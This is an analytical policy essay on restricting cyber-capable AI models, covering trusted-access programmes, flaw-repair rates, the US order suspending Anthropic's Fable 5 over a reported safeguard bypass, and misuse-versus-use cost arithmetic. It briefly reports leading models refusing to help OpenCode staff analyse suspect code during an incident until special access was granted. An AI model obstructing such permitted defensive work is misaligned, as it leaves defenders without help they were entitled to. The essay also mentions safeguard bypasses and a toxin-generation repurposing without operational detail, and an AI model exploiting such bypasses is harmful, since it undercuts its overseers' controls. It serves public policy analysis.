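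Justicz's earlier discovery in the same code was a better credential than a licence. A public record of finding flaws and reporting them responsibly is hard to fake, and it is evidence of how someone behaves. I think developers should give such a record more weight than an employer's name, especially when they vet independent researchers.

Vetting also can't establish who will use an account later. In October 2026 intruders attacked OpenCode, an open software platform, for two days and took its keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. A key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, and it works for anyone who has it. The address list for GPT-6 Cyber is a sensible safeguard because a stolen key doesn't work from an unapproved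 network, but it doesn't help if the intruder already controls a computer inside the approved one. A physical security key stops someone who has only a stolen password, but not an employee who has taken a bribe.

Developers can reduce the risk from each member, but the total risk grows as they admit more people. Suppose that each member independently has a one in a thousand chance per year of misusing the access or losing it to a criminal. With 50 members, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5 percent. With 5,000 members, it is over 99 percent. The developer of a programme as wide as Blue therefore has to assume that some members are dangerous, and limit what any one account can do before somebody notices. The developer of a programme as narrow as Glasswing was at first can rely more on choosing members carefully, although each partner is an organisation with many employees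 who could steal or misuse the access.

Monitoring can catch what vetting misses, but it requires defenders to let an AI company see very sensitive work, such as descriptions of unrepaired flaws. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Johnson reports that many were angry because they feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Matin later said that members could still opt out of training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That purpose is reasonable, but members can't verify that the company limits itself to it.

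### Who is left out

Supporters of trusted access argue that defenders need a head start. OpenAI wants to equip them "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale", and Anthropic warns that if other developers release similar models without safeguards, attacks could become much more frequent and less predictable. If such attacks are coming, giving the model to some defenders now is better than giving it to none.

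Many defenders are outside these programmes, though. Fernholz notes that OpenAI counts only "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, however skilled they are. Justicz thinks OpenAI has recently made Blue worse at finding flaws. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were switching from the American models to open ones, including Chinese ones, because the safeguards interfered with their work.

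All the launch partners that Anthropic named for Glasswing have their headquarters in the United States, so researchers and companies elsewhere had particular reason to complain. The later expansion reduced the unevenness that Mosk warned about, but a bank or hospital in a country with no members still depends on someone else to find the flaws in its local software.

The most common complaint is that the rules restrict defenders while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is partly right. An excluded defender can download the same open-weight models as an attacker, so exclusion doesn't leave her with worse tools than he has. But she doesn't get the head start that is supposed to justify the programme. She may also find a downloaded model hard to use if she works for a small firm without the computers to run it, or if her employer forbids Chinese software.

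Applying during an emergency is also a problem. When OpenCode's staff investigated the attack on their platform, the leading models helped at first but refused once the staff uploaded code that might be malicious. The staff had to get special access through OpenAI's programme before they could continue. An organisation that already had approval could have skipped this step, but small organisations are the least likely to have applied in advance.

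OpenAI's main response is to offer $1 billion in Daybreak credits. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, charities and open-source maintainers. The credits help with the cost of using the models, which can be considerable. Justicz, for example, spent about $5,000 to find several exploits. OpenAI doesn't promise applicants access to any model, so the credits don't settle who is eligible.

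Letting a company decide who counts as trustworthy is also uncomfortable. OpenAI promised objective criteria in April, but an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is a matter of opinion. The people judging it work for a company that sells security products and may compete with the applicant. A government that approved customers itself could also favour some unfairly. But companies could publish how many applicants they reject and for what kinds of reasons, and let an outsider hear appeals, without revealing anything about the model.

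### Have defenders used the head start?

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and repair them.

Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that by the same date Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and could confirm repairs for 97, or about 6 percent. Maintainers did better with the most serious flaws, repairing 75 of 530 rated high or critical (about 14 percent), according to a press report on longform.social. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design repairs.

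The Alliance also calculates that maintainers had repaired less than 1 percent of everything found, which is too pessimistic. The ten thousand flaws include those partners found in their own software, while the 97 repairs are only in open-source projects that Anthropic had contacted. Partners may have repaired many of the flaws in their own software without announcing it.

Outsiders have had trouble checking these claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and concluded that AI is very useful for finding flaws, but that the ledger had many discrepancies. For example, Anthropic had updated the ledger only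 twice, in bulk, so the date beside a finding might not be the day it appeared there. Mosk's comparison of firms' disclosures is better evidence of a benefit because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's count, though the disclosed flaws may not have been fixed.

GPT-6 Cyber has produced similar results. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated them all as high severity. Mozilla's rating makes this result more convincing than a score on OpenAI's own test. The researchers also used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. An earlier OpenAI model produced 166 exploits with the same testing system.

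Accounts of the repairs differ. Johnson wrote that the owners had patched all the flaws, but ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches and that other fixes were still in progress. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* said only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. The repairs were probably still incomplete, since fixing hundreds of kernel flaws takes time.

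If maintainers made all 97 confirmed Glasswing repairs in the 45 days after the launch, they repaired roughly two flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost two years to repair the other 1,499. They would probably speed up, because many of the reports were new and a repair takes a while to write and test. But the speed of repair still matters, because open-weight models are close enough behind the leading ones that many of these flaws could still be open when anyone can download a model able to find them.

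Admitting more people to search for flaws would therefore help less than it seems, unless someone also helps with the repairs. Both companies appear to understand this. OpenAI sends suggested patches with its findings, and Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Mozilla employs engineers who can review a suggested patch and send it to millions of users, but even a correct patch adds work for a volunteer who maintains a library alone in the evenings.

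## How well have governments decided what to restrict?

AI companies usually decide who may use a restricted model. In June 2026 the US government took that decision away from Anthropic, and for two weeks none of the company's customers could use its two newest models.

The government had only just begun to set up a procedure for such decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could offer their most advanced models to the government for national security checks before release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, participation was voluntary, the checks could take up to 30 days, and officials were still working out the details.

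Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the US government had also approved the launch, but that claim rests on one anonymous person close to the company, who spoke to Reuters.

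### From a phone call to an order

By Thursday 11 June, Amazon had told senior officials that its researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon had reasons to want the launch to succeed because it is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. Nobody has established whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

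Officials then spent about 24 hours discussing the model and trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven of them, including the commerce secretary, the national cyber director, Bessent and several White House aides. None of the seven came from the federal centre that tests AI models, although its staff may have advised them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the officials that the bypass was narrow and did not give access to the rest of what the safeguards protect.

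The government and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration talked to Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that officials would also have accepted a fix for the bypass, but 90 minutes is hardly enough time to retrain a filter and check that it works.

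At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

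The company couldn't tell which users the restriction covered, so it cut off all of them. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. An outage that affects American customers puts more pressure on the American government. But Anthropic's stated reason is believable, since few online services ask users for proof of nationality.

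### What evidence did the government have?

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them from someone else, but the letter did not include the facts behind this warning. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not find out what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter with it, and that it blocks access from inside China.

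The officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Without its filters, the model behind Fable 5 could write working attacks on a web browser in most attempts. On that Friday afternoon, nobody could tell whether the bypass reached only minor flaws or was the first step towards those attacks. As in Judge Warren's hydrogen bomb case, officials could undo a mistaken ban but not the harm from a mistaken release.

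Anthropic replied that it had found weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. Because Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its products back, the result needs outside support.

Anthropic's position has some support. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them at large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Few of them can have studied the bypass closely by then, so the letter is better evidence of opinion in the field than of the facts. Neither Stamos nor the signatories claimed to have repeated the experiment. Still, the public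 evidence favours Anthropic on this point, and the government published no evidence to the contrary.

If weaker models could do the same work, the order protected very little, because it left those models on sale. The order would make sense if officials believed the bypass could also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had. They would then have needed to test which abilities the bypass unlocked, and no public account mentions such a test before the order.

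Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled a model over one such weakness would have to stop nearly all new launches. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The order was badly targeted, whatever the danger was. The few organisations with Mythos 5 did not need a bypass, because Anthropic had already lifted some safeguards for them. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could still have used Fable 5, but a Canadian researcher at Anthropic could not use it for her job. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California similarly called the ban "not well thought-out" because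 it hit allies too. Nationality is easy to write into a rule but is a poor guide to danger, much as an author's religion was when the Church banned medical books.

No published evidence connects the June order to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the government, though some people may suspect that officials wanted to punish the company. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Within two weeks of the June order, the government had asked OpenAI to limit a launch as well.

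### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export law, which American officials had earlier stretched to cover encryption programs. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

A second law firm, Mayer Brown, writes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the letter cited two provisions as its legal basis. One, from a 2018 law, lets the Commerce Department set temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will end up with a hostile country's military intelligence service.

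Both provisions apply to exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5's parameters stayed on servers, while users abroad sent questions and received answers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if the company transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power.

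The letter also seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not say what that item was. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills provide a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence. But the provision on military intelligence names particular countries, and the firm finds no precedent for using it against every foreigner.

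Reddie notes, however, that export law looks broad enough at first sight to cover AI systems, and that officials increasingly see access to a powerful model as a transfer in itself. This view makes some sense, because a foreign agency that wants a working exploit doesn't need the model's parameters if it can get the exploit from the model's answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

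Mayer Brown suggests that in future, once officials know which technical features of a model worry them, they could publish a control on any model with those features. Every developer would then know which models were covered. To do this, the government would have to be able to describe the danger, which it had not done in its letter to Anthropic.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of these partners could also use the model.

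Fable 5 had to wait longer, even though it was the version with more safeguards. The government had switched from excluding people by nationality to choosing organisations by name, which gave it a reason to trust each recipient and gave Anthropic a list it could enforce. The result resembled the access programme Anthropic had been running before the government stepped in.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. By then Anthropic had retrained its filter to block the reported bypass.

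Anthropic also says that researchers at the federal testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had treated as too weak in its order.

When it announced the return, Anthropic made several promises to the government:

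- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell them about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

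Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, so it is hard to tell whether the government demanded them in return for lifting the controls. The commitments will probably give officials better information next time. But other developers most need to know what kind of bypass would lead the government to take a model down again, and they can't learn that from the commitments.

### The first customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

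On 26 June, the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI announced that only a "small group of trusted partners" could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. About 20 customers got access at first.

Accounts differ on how these customers were picked. The Los Angeles Times described them as approved by the Trump administration, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation. The remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fits the newspaper's account. TechCentral reported that he wrote that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders could not judge whether they were well chosen.

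The government handled this case better than the first. It limited the model before the public relied on it, so nobody lost access in the middle of their work. OpenAI could also plan to widen access over the following weeks.

The reason for the restriction was less clear. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI also admitted that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and cited this as a reason for a gradual release. Limiting the model to a few users for a short period is a sensible response to that uncertainty. The government's case for doing so would be stronger if it had published what it hoped to learn in those weeks and what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

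The executive order had made such checks voluntary, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse so soon after its main rival lost two products in an evening.

### Who tests models for governments?

The federal testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letters. In June it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump ordered agencies in late September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

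The table compares its position with those of AISI and the European Commission. The Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act, and it has been able to use them against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| Body | How it gets access to a model | What it can do about a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Voluntary agreements with developers | Advise other officials; its published mandate includes no power to stop a release |
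| AISI (United Kingdom) | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Advise ministers and developers, and publish its findings |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and, in some cases, access to the model for its own evaluation | Can require a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose fines |

CAISSI's mandate is mostly to help industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as companies' main point of contact in the government for testing. The center leads unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is awkward for a body that may have to find fault with American models.

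The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been gaining access to companies' models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. But the centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

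The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has issued guidance for developers under its new name on preparing for incidents in training and testing, but the public can't learn from that guidance what the centre found when it tested the developers' models.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November staff were answering informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology companies, while others think the move could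 bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. Having testers present might have helped the people making the decision in June, but testers who depend on the president's staff may find it harder to tell those staff that they are wrong.

AISI is much better funded and publishes detailed results, but it has no power to delay a launch and has to fit its work around the companies' plans. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the institute had finished testing it.

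The European Commission has far stronger legal powers. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect about seven weeks after the June order, too late to affect it. The Commission can also demand access to a model, but it still needs people who know how to test one. And because the EU's code of practice lets developers define their own danger levels, the Commission will often start from the company's view of what counts as dangerous.

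Regulators can test older products, such as cars, more easily than AI models. American safety officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards, and they can buy the cars like anyone else. Government testers can't buy a model before its release or a version without its filters, so they need the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to give them access.

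### Evaluators inside the company

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had brought outside evaluators into the company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names them as the research organisation METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and reports that they have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models.

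An evaluator who works inside the company could avoid several problems that outside testers have. She can see a model while it is still in training, use versions that the public never gets, and ask the engineers why a test failed. She can also check the impressions of the company's own experts, which outsiders could not do when Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1.

However, the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill, because AI companies can limit such evaluators' access or stop using them, as La Nación notes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, but they work for the government, and a plant's owner can't remove them. Embedded evaluators would be more convincing if they had the right to publish disagreements with Anthropic without its permission.

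Amodei announced at the same time that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks to improve its safeguards, or longer if they were not good enough by January. He suggested that Congress could give CAISSI the power to decide when a pause in training is necessary, which would finally put testing and authority in one body. But the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, so Congress would have to strengthen it before letting it stop some of the most expensive projects in the world.

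### Why June went wrong

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma fits the executive order of 2 June quite well. Officials had to design a system of checks before they knew which abilities would matter most, so they made the system voluntary and left the details for later. The dilemma also applies to the larger question of whether models like Mythos 5 will help attackers or defenders more, which nobody could answer in advance.

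It doesn't explain the order of 12 June. The officials had not waited too long, since Fable 5 was three days old and went offline within five hours of the letter. Because Anthropic still controlled the model, the government could stop it as easily after the launch as before. Officials needed to know whether weaker models could do the same things, and they didn't have to wait to find out, since Anthropic had part of the answer that evening. Open-weight models are different because a government loses most of its control on the day of release, long before anyone depends on them.

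Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The June order was not so bad by that standard, because the government replaced it within weeks, whereas the restriction on Copernicus's book lasted two centuries.

A better explanation for what happened in June is that the government depended on the industry for its information. Amodei had warned officials in April about Mythos's hacking skills. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Amodei "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington. Anthropic also worked with officials while they prepared the executive order. When Anthropic told officials in June that the bypass was minor, they did not believe it, though they had believed the earlier warning. Their doubt is understandable, because a company has a commercial reason to play down a fault in its own product.

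In June the government was stricter than the public evidence supports, though people usually worry that a regulator in its position will be too lenient. Officials who depend on a company's word but don't trust it have little to base a decision on except the worst case. Anthropic was not their only source, since Amazon raised the alarm, but Amazon also has interests of its own.

A small group of government testers could have spent a weekend giving several models the task in Amazon's report and comparing the results. The federal centre already had testing agreements with some leading developers, so it could probably have done this in June if officials had waited until Monday.

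## When is partial restriction better than open release or withholding the whole model?

Even if government testers had spent a weekend on Amazon's report in June, officials would still have had to decide how much added danger justified taking Fable 5 away from its users. Developers face a similar decision before every launch. They can publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, offer the model with some capabilities restricted, or withhold it entirely. Partial restriction is a compromise between the other two, but if done badly, it can obstruct honest users and still let attackers through.

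### Comparing the harm prevented with the use lost

Anderljung and Hazell point out that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. They suggest judging a restriction by two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from good use:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of good uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a good use)

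The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught good use)

A restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys if its targetedness ratio, multiplied by the ratio of total harm from misuse to total benefit, is more than 1. For example, a filter that catches 80 percent of misuses and 4 percent of good uses catches misuses at 20 times the rate of good uses. If a caught attacker loses all of the model's help and a caught honest user loses only half, the targetedness ratio is 40. The filter is then worthwhile if the total harm from misuse is more than a fortieth of the total benefit.

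A developer that restricts a capability acts before anyone has done anything wrong. Other people can act later, by blocking the harm before it reaches the victim or by punishing the person responsible. Anderljung and Hazell expect later measures to be generally better targeted, because the people who apply them know more. A developer may see only a request for a friendly sales email, while a mail provider can see that someone has sent the same email to 100,000 strangers. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would get 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filtering.

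Restricting a capability before anyone misuses it is better when later measures would come too late to prevent the harm. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, and made it reward toxicity instead. Running on an ordinary 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting everyone against an unfamiliar poison is very hard, and punishing the attacker doesn't help the victims. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour running such programs as a service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results.

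This would not stop everyone, because the two researchers built their program from public data and software. But an attacker also has to make the poison, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls outside AI, such as chemical companies screening their orders, probably matter even more. A developer can also help people who act later without blocking any use, for instance by logging who asked for what.

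### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain misuse of a model would cost $100 billion and that the model's good uses are worth $10 billion a year. A restriction would halve the yearly chance of the misuse but lose 5 percent of the good use, or $500 million a year. The restriction would then be better than open release if the yearly chance of the misuse without it were above 1 percent.

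If *p* is the yearly chance of the misuse without the restriction, the restriction prevents an expected loss of

0.5 × *p* × $100 billion = *p* × $50 billion

This equals the $500 million cost when *p* is 1 percent, so the restriction is worthwhile if the yearly chance is higher than that. The two ratios give the same threshold. At 1 percent, the expected harm is $1 billion, or 0.1 times the benefit, and the restriction reduces harm by 10 times as large a share as it reduces use, so the product of the ratios is 1.

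The table adds the option of withholding the whole model, which is assumed to remove all the benefit and harm. It shows the benefit minus the expected harm, in billions of dollars a year.

| Yearly chance of the misuse | No restriction | Partial restriction | Whole model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.45 | 0 |
| 1% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 30% | −20 | −5.5 | 0 |

Partial restriction is better than open release or withholding the whole model when the chance of misuse is between 1 and 19 percent. That range depends on how well the restriction separates misuse from good use. If the restriction lowered the chance of misuse by only a tenth, with the same loss of good use, the range would shrink to between 5 and about 10.6 percent.

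A restriction that lowered both misuse and good use by 5 percent would never be the best choice, because the ratio of harm to good would stay the same. If the unrestricted model did more good than harm, the developer should release all of it, and if it did more harm than good, the developer should release none. So however dangerous the model is, a partial restriction can be the best choice only if its targetedness ratio (the percentage reduction in misuse divided by the percentage reduction in good use) is above 1.

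The calculation also counts a dollar lost by a victim the same as a dollar gained by a customer, but a company might not. If a developer kept all the benefit but expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its private break-even point would be 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Governments can narrow this gap by making companies bear more of the loss. Anderljung and Hazell cite an American law that lets credit card holders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

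### When nobody knows the chance of misuse

Nobody can say how likely a new model is to contribute to a $100 billion disaster. Suppose that experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent a year. At the low estimate, the restriction costs $450 million a year more than it saves, and at the high estimate it saves $4.5 billion a year more than it costs. If those were the only two possibilities, the restriction would save more than it costs on average as long as the high estimate had more than a one in eleven chance of being right.

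This result depends on where the range lies. If the estimates ran from 0.01 to 1 percent, also a hundredfold range, the restriction would at best break even.

A cautious developer can give up benefits worth somewhat more than the average expected loss to avoid a disaster, much as people pay more to insure their houses than they expect to lose. This is more defensible than assuming the worst estimate of the risk, which would let the person with the highest estimate make the decision. The developer would restrict the model if that estimate were 10 percent, but withhold it completely if it were 30 percent.

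Whether a developer can reverse its choice also matters. Suppose that the 0.1 and 10 percent estimates are equally likely, and that a study will show in six months which is right. Compared with never restricting the model, the average gain over the first year is:

- about $2.1 billion if the developer restricts the model at once and lifts the restriction if the study finds the lower chance;
- about $1.1 billion if it runs the model as an unrestricted service and adds the restriction if the study finds the higher chance;
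- nothing if it publishes the parameters, because it can no longer act on the result.

Waiting for information is useful only if someone is collecting it. Just watching for disasters is a very slow way to learn. Even if the true chance of a disaster were 10 percent a year, there would be about a 95 percent chance of none in the first six months. A developer that began with even odds between that estimate and a lower one should still give the higher one about a 49 percent chance after six months without a disaster. Tests, trials with novices and reviews of blocked requests can change the estimate much faster.

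In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should not wait for clear evidence. He asks which events would leave them unable to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. Before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do, and nobody knows how many untracked AI chips would be too many. Governments might therefore pass a point of no return without noticing.

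Barnett recommends steps that he thinks cost fairly little now, such as tracking AI chips and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. His argument works well for these steps but is weaker for expensive ones, because people could say of almost any poorly understood technology that the warning might come too late.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release can argue that publishing a model is a safety measure because outside researchers can examine it without the developer's permission, defenders everywhere can use it, and no company or government can decide alone who gets it.

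The case for outside scrutiny is strong because developers know so little about their own models. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour some restrictions, warn that giving academics less access could greatly reduce society's ability to understand powerful AI systems. Much of the research on reading a model's activations or removing its knowledge requires direct access to its parameters, and a company may not give its critics that access.

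When outsiders find a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers can fix it and users can install the new version. Outsiders can also find flaws in a published model, but nobody can make an attacker install a safer version. Their scrutiny is therefore more useful for deciding how to handle the next model than for fixing the published one. A developer could get some of this benefit before publishing a model by giving outside researchers supervised access to its parameters.

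How much a restriction weakens defence depends on how many defenders it excludes and what they would have done with the model. For example, a restriction might lower the chance of an attack using the model from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while the chance of attackers doing the same damage with other tools is 4 percent. If wide access to the model would let defenders find and repair enough flaws to reduce that 4 percent to 3, the restriction would prevent half a percentage point of risk but forgo a reduction of one percentage point.

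The argument that open release helps defenders is most plausible in cybersecurity. Anderljung and Hazell mention the idea that defenders might eventually find and fix every flaw in their code, if flawless code is possible. Trusted access programmes give defenders some of this advantage, but they leave out many of the people who maintain small projects and local systems. The argument is much weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine against a new virus has to be developed, tested and manufactured.

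The June order is good evidence for the argument about dispersed power, because one letter was enough to take Fable 5 away from everyone. No official could have done that to a model that people ran on their own computers. A hospital or newspaper that depends on AI has a reasonable interest in a tool that a distant company or government can't switch off. Supporters of open release have to accept that the same independence would also protect criminals.

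Barnett's proposals show how the two concerns can conflict. He wants AI chips to stay in a small number of large data centres so governments can monitor them. He also expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint. Keeping the chips concentrated might add to the power of the companies that own them.

The case for open release is strongest when a model adds little to what anyone can already download. To check this, a developer would need to make a serious effort to bring out the abilities of both its own model and the downloadable ones, and then compare them.

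### How long does a restriction last?

A restriction on a leading model loses much of its value once people can download another model with the same capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimated a lag of three to twelve months for open-weight models generally.

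Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He was describing the leading companies in each country, so his figure doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag behind.

In the invented example, a developer might keep its restriction for a year even though an equivalent open-weight model appears after four to seven months. It would then pay the full $500 million for only part of a year's protection. The break-even chance would rise from 1 percent a year to 3 percent if the protection lasted four months, or to about 1.7 percent if it lasted seven. If the developer dropped the restriction as soon as it stopped protecting anyone, the break-even chance would stay at 1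 percent.

A single figure for the lag can be misleading, because open-weight models may catch up on some skills before others, as GLM-5.2 did with the early steps of the simulated attack on a company network. Restricting whole attacks might therefore still be useful after restricting the early steps no longer is. In biology, having an equivalent model may matter less, because an attacker still needs materials and practice.

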